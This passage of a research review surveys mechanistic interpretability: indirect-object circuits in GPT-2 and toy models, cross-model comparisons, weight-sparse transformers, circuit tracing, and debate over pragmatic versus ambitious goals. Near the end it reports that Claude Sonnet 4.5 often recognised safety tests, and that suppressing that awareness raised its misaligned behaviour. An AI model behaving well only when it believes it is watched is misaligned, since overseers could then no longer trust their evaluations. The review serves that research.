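| First head adds | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second head adds | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 1 |

If only these six names are possible, the first head alone would give Mary and John a probability of 49% each. The second head alone would rule out John but give Mary and the four absent names 20% each. Together, the two heads give Mary 97%.

Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. This is true of the average attention, but the head can't be picking out the unrepeated name in each sequence. As in one-layer induction, the third name can't change the ratio of attention between the first two, so the ratio is the same in "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary". The average pattern can arise if the head attends more strongly to some names than to others. If it attends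 more strongly to Mary, a single Mary gets most of the attention, but two Marys split it.

A simpler explanation is that the model adds the first two names and subtracts the third. When Adhikari gave all the names the same embedding, the second head attended mainly to the third position. A model trained without position vectors reached only about 70% accuracy.

### Why the circuits differ

In the toy task, the third name is always the repeated one, so the model never has to detect a repeat. In the sentences given to GPT-2, the names appear at varying positions among other words, so the model has to find the repeated name and move that information to the end of the sentence. The duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads do this.

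The two models also eliminate the wrong name at different steps. GPT-2 directs the name movers' attention away from "John", so they copy little of it. The toy model copies both names and then subtracts the wrong one. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 also subtract a name, but it is mostly "Mary", the right answer, so they could mislead someone who expected GPT-2 to work like the toy model.

Unlike the heads in the two-head model, GPT-2's heads have other uses. On random repeated tokens, most of its name movers and backup name movers also raise the logit of the token that comes next. *Test, then Route* (2026) found some similar sharing in Google's Gemma-3-4B, where three of the ten heads that carry the name to the output also help the model follow if-then rules given in the prompt.

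Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because the models learn so many tasks at once. That may be true, but this experiment can't show it, since the toy model solves an easier problem and there were no unseen sequences to test it on. Training a small model on sentences in which the position of the repeated name varies would make the comparison fairer.

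A two-layer version with one head per layer is somewhat more like GPT-2 because it relies on composition between layers. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy, while removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points and removing it from the keys lowered it by 27. GPT-2 also relies on Q-composition at the name movers and V-composition at the S-inhibition heads, but using the same types of composition does not mean that the two models use the same algorithm.

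### The narrow-task exchange

Researchers had discussed this choice of method in 2023, in the exchange that followed Shlegeris's criticism of skip-trigrams. A researcher at Redwood doubted that studying GPT-2 on this task was much more interesting than training a model on the same kind of sentence and interpreting that model. The researcher had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of web text and thought the exact task was too marginal in such text for GPT-2 to have much reason to do it well. But there was also a case for narrow studies of real models, because people will want to know why a particular model behaved strangely in a particular situation.

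Chris Olah replied that he might prefer the toy model of the two. He expected a real model to have many other circuits superimposed on the one under study. A narrow set of prompts would leave those other circuits inactive, so an explanation based on those prompts could be misleading on other text. An explanation of a toy model is more likely to be true of that model, and it is obvious that one still has to ask how well it applies to larger ones.

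Adhikari's later results fit Olah's view of toy models fairly well. The two-head model is simple enough to explain almost completely, but the explanation would have been a poor guide to GPT-2. I think the results also strengthen the case for studying GPT-2 itself. Backup heads and induction heads that act as pointers were among the most surprising findings in GPT-2, and nothing in the two-head model would have suggested either.

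### One task, several circuits

Even within GPT-2 small, the circuit depends on the sentence. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which signals a head needs to attend where it does. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the subject or the indirect object came first. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, as Mary does in "John and Mary", four heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. This agrees with the earlier finding that position matters more than identity, and means Wang's averages combined at least two mechanisms.

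In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits varied with the wording rather than the order of the names. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 passed a test of whether they were better than chance. The evidence for the groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for what the signals mean.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to the task, such as using three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on a related variant. In three of the 21 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's variant. Only one circuit did in 14 pairs, and neither did in four. In GPT-2 small, no pair worked in both directions.

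Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, asked whether different models rely on heads with the same kind of attention pattern to do the task. Xu selected heads in three models by the patterns Wang's group had described, ablated each set of heads, and measured how often the right name was still the top prediction. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
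|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

All three models rank the correct name above the subject's name at least 99.6% of the time, but each depends most on a different kind of head. Measuring accuracy alone would miss some effects, since ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy unchanged.

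These differences are unlikely to be noise, since random heads from the same layers usually had much smaller effects. But backup heads can compensate for ablated ones. Ablating GPT-2's three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, so a test like Xu's could make even those heads look unimportant. Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B, where ablating the name movers alone helps slightly but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads makes the model prefer the wrong name. Each model also has only one trained copy, so some of the variation could come from random initialization.

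Xu left GPT-2 small out of the table because it seemed unable to do the task, ranking the correct name above the other only 57% of the time. This conflicts with Wang's 99.3%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also found GPT-2 small nearly perfect by logit difference, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% accuracy. Xu's low figure probably comes from the prompts or the scoring.

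In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) proposes that the design of attention determines how concentrated the circuit is. Causing 80% damage to indirect object identification required removing two to five heads in three Pythia models, but only one in each of three Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, so removing one shared part disrupts all of them.

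The result is weaker than it looks. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in layer 0, and ablating that layer also destroys their recall of facts, so that layer may process input for everything the model does. Xu found that ablating any five layer-0 heads can badly damage a model, but Venkatesh compared the critical head only with random heads from middle layers. The Pythia and Qwen models also differ in their training data. In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-1.4B preferred the right name by only 0.41 logits, about a tenth of what Xu measured for the slightly smaller Pythia 1B. The two studies may therefore not have measured quite the same behaviour.

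## Why small-model results may or may not hold in large models

A toy transformer has the same basic design as a large one and learns the same task, predicting the next token. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues expected their framework to remain at least partly relevant for much larger models, though they thought full reverse-engineering was a very long way off.

Neel Nanda has since given two reasons for studying toy language models. One is that some circuits may recur at every size, as induction heads seem to. The other is that researchers learn from small models how to think about transformers in general, for example by separating QK circuits from OV circuits. He was less sure of the second reason, because some techniques that work well in toy models work less well in larger ones. He guessed that enough carries over to justify a lot of work, as long as researchers also test how much does.

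### What changes with size

Large transformers have the same additive residual stream as one-layer models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, has 80 layers of 64 heads each. If researchers hold the final rescaling fixed, each logit is the sum of one term for each of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, plus one for the embedding. They can therefore measure what a head adds directly to a logit, just as in a one-layer model. But a head in layer 10 can also affect the logit through the 70 layers after it, and its direct term doesn't include those effects.

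The MLP layers, which attention-only models lack, are a bigger problem. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the attention heads in a layer typically have 4d² weights in total and the MLP has 8d², or two thirds of the layer's weights.

Components also have more than one function, as head 1.4 did in the four-layer docstring model. A large model has many more kinds of text to predict, so an explanation based on one narrow set of prompts may cover even less of what a head does.

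Finally, researchers look for tasks with a one-token answer and an obvious wrong alternative, because the difference between two logits is easy to measure. This is sensible for a single study, but it means the behaviours with published circuits are not a random sample. In all three studies below, the researchers chose their tasks partly for convenience.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the existing methods to Chinchilla. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to give the right letter. This table compares its accuracy with that of smaller models in the same family, scored either by the letter or by the text of the answer:

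| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives 25% accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model has learned a few of the answers but can't match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the matching step is hard for a network to learn.

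To find the end of the circuit, they measured how much each head and MLP layer adds to the logit of the right letter, minus the average it adds to all four letters. For example, a head that adds 3 to the right letter and 1 to each of the others has a net effect of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. They used 128 prompts from six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different right answer, Chinchilla mostly switched to that prompt's letter.

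The heads they studied most closely, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. Other heads, such as head 18 in layer 24, attend to the text of the right answer and pass information to the correct letter heads' queries, which is Q-composition, as in the two-layer models.

The queries and keys were harder to interpret. The heads apparently respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the letters A to D themselves. On ordinary questions, three dimensions of each worked as well as all of them, and these seemed to encode "Nth item in a list". But when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. It should have worked equally well with any labels if the heads responded only to position.

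Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as relatively noisy and sometimes contradictory. For instance, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They also concentrated on the last steps of the circuit and treated each MLP layer as a single unit. The study shows that the methods work on a large model, but it can't show whether a small model's circuit would reappear in a large one, because no smaller Chinchilla model can do the task.

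### One family of models, from 70 million parameters up

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits for the same tasks in models of different sizes. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each over 300 billion tokens of training. They traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only accuracy in larger models, up to 12 billion.

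One of their four tasks was indirect object identification. The others were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Patching every connection in every snapshot would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

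Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text, and the heads involved appeared at similar times. Name movers, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Individual heads then changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model's performance held steady.

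The researchers tested three links in the indirect-object circuit to see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. The links ran from the name movers and copy-suppression heads to the logits, from the S-inhibition heads to those heads, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could act at that point. If these effects were 1.5 and 2 logits, for example, the score would be 75%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final link, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not shift sharply when heads changed roles.

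This is good evidence that the general algorithm can stay the same when the heads that carry it out change. But with a score just above 50%, other mechanisms may also contribute, and some details differ. The circuit in Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy-suppression heads lower the correct name's logit in GPT-2, but in the Pythia models they help by lowering the wrong name's logit. Larger models also tend to have larger circuits, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

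All the Pythia models have a similar architecture and the same training data. Xu later found that the OLMo models depended on different heads for this task than the Pythia models did, which suggests that the consistency may not extend to other families. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do. They think it very possible that results would be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

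### Training a model to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make models readable without making them tiny. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

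They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each removed part, such as one neuron or one entry of a head's key, with its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with the same loss on the training text.

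The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron for its keys, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the second neuron for its values, so it copies the type of mark and the model closes the string correctly.

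Elhage and colleagues described this same separation between where a head attends and what it copies. Here the researchers trace it through individual weights and include an MLP layer. Another circuit, which they understand less completely, tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. In it, one head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its value, and a later head finds that token when the name comes up again. An induction head uses almost the same two steps.

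The best evidence that the findings apply to dense models comes from a circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and the model correctly closes both, but two in 20 tokens give 0.1 and it closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would cause this error, and the complete model did make it. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so studying the circuit did reveal a weakness in ordinary models. Those models may not count brackets in the same way, though, since any signal that weakens with length could cause the error.

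The group also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the researchers picked the parts to change by hand.

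Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to ever produce a frontier model.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that pruning can produce a circuit the model doesn't use. One test was a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. A circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 parts.

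Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the answer is "him". During pruning, the two people were always a man and a woman, so a circuit could get the answer from either name. Drori then tried prompts with two men or two women. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, apparently because they had used the wrong name.

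Layer normalisation, which the 2021 analysis mostly set aside, is part of the reason. Pruning makes the final residual-stream vector smaller, so the last normalisation step scales it up more, which exaggerates the effect of the few remaining parts. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

Drori replaced removed parts with zero, whereas Gao's group used their averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism also applies to pruning, not to sparse training itself. Another follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. The criticism doesn't affect Gao's bracket prediction either, because the group confirmed it in the unpruned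 model.

### What circuit tracing kept

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their aim was to trace paths through a full-sized commercial model, and they kept some of the 2021 approach and replaced the rest:

| Analysis of attention-only models (2021) | Circuit tracing (2025) |
|---|---|
| The output is a sum of paths | Kept, but for one prompt at a time |
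| Virtual weights connect distant components | Kept, as connections between features |
| Attention patterns can be frozen | Kept, with normalisation frozen too |
| QK circuits explain where heads attend | Left out of the graphs |
| The model has no MLP layers | A transcoder stands in for the MLP layers |
| Tables cover every possible prompt | Mostly replaced by a separate graph for each prompt |

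To deal with the MLP layers, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and, unlike a feature in a transcoder for a single MLP layer, of every later layer. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the effect of one feature on the input of another is simply

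effect = activity of the first feature × virtual weight

If the first feature has an activity of 2 and the virtual weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to the second feature's input. All these effects add up, so researchers can draw the prediction as a graph and follow the largest connections back to the prompt.

In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. The graph can't show this because the attention patterns are held fixed, so it traces the information that moved between words without explaining why it moved.

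When the transcoder replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about 50% of test prompts. For each graph, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt. This makes the output match the model's exactly, but it leaves part of the calculation unexplained, and the graph might still describe a different mechanism from the model's own. Experiments that changed features generally supported the graphs, with some exceptions. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

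They could also multiply out virtual weights that apply to every prompt, as the 2021 group did, but interference made these weights harder to interpret than single-prompt graphs. They still used them to study the addition of small numbers.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on how GPT-2 small completes a span of years. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. The transcoder's features did not simply reproduce this mechanism. There were recognisable features for larger numbers, but one of the most influential promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Goodfire suggests that studying one feature in isolation may hide what it does together with the others.

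### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, wrote that by July 2025 Nanda no longer hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. That December, the Google DeepMind interpretability team, which Nanda leads, explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own.

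Several obstacles it lists are absent or much milder in toy models. In larger models, superposition can extend across many layers, and backup components make ablations hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations and use tools, while most circuit studies explain how a model produces a single token. The team saw no sign that the errors of sparse autoencoders would disappear or that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough. Gao and colleagues largely agree about the cost.

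The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems in current models that resemble a larger safety problem. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that showed no misaligned behaviour in existing safety tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers didn't need to understand the model fully, but they relied on being able to add and subtract directions in its activity.

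*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard favours the wrong work. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and if researchers compare the results only with those of methods that don't study internals, the projects that survive may not be the ones that improved anyone's understanding. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one critic argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps.

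DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and calls it one bet among several. But it thinks researchers should judge the work by its results on tasks rather than by how closely a method reconstructs a model's activity. How to judge the work is the main point of disagreement, because an explanation could be correct but have no immediate use.

Gao and colleagues still defend the ambitious aim. They propose building a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, finding the patterns that recur in their circuits, and looking for the same patterns in frontier models. This extends Nanda's original argument for toy models to larger ones, and it also assumes that circuits recur. They admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. As a less demanding alternative, they suggest using bridges to study only a narrow behaviour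 such as deception, which is much closer to what DeepMind's team wants.

The ambitious aim faces obstacles besides size. The Alignment Research Center could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters by its own strict standard, even though that network involved no long conversations or tools. In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the safety problems that behavioural testing handles badly.
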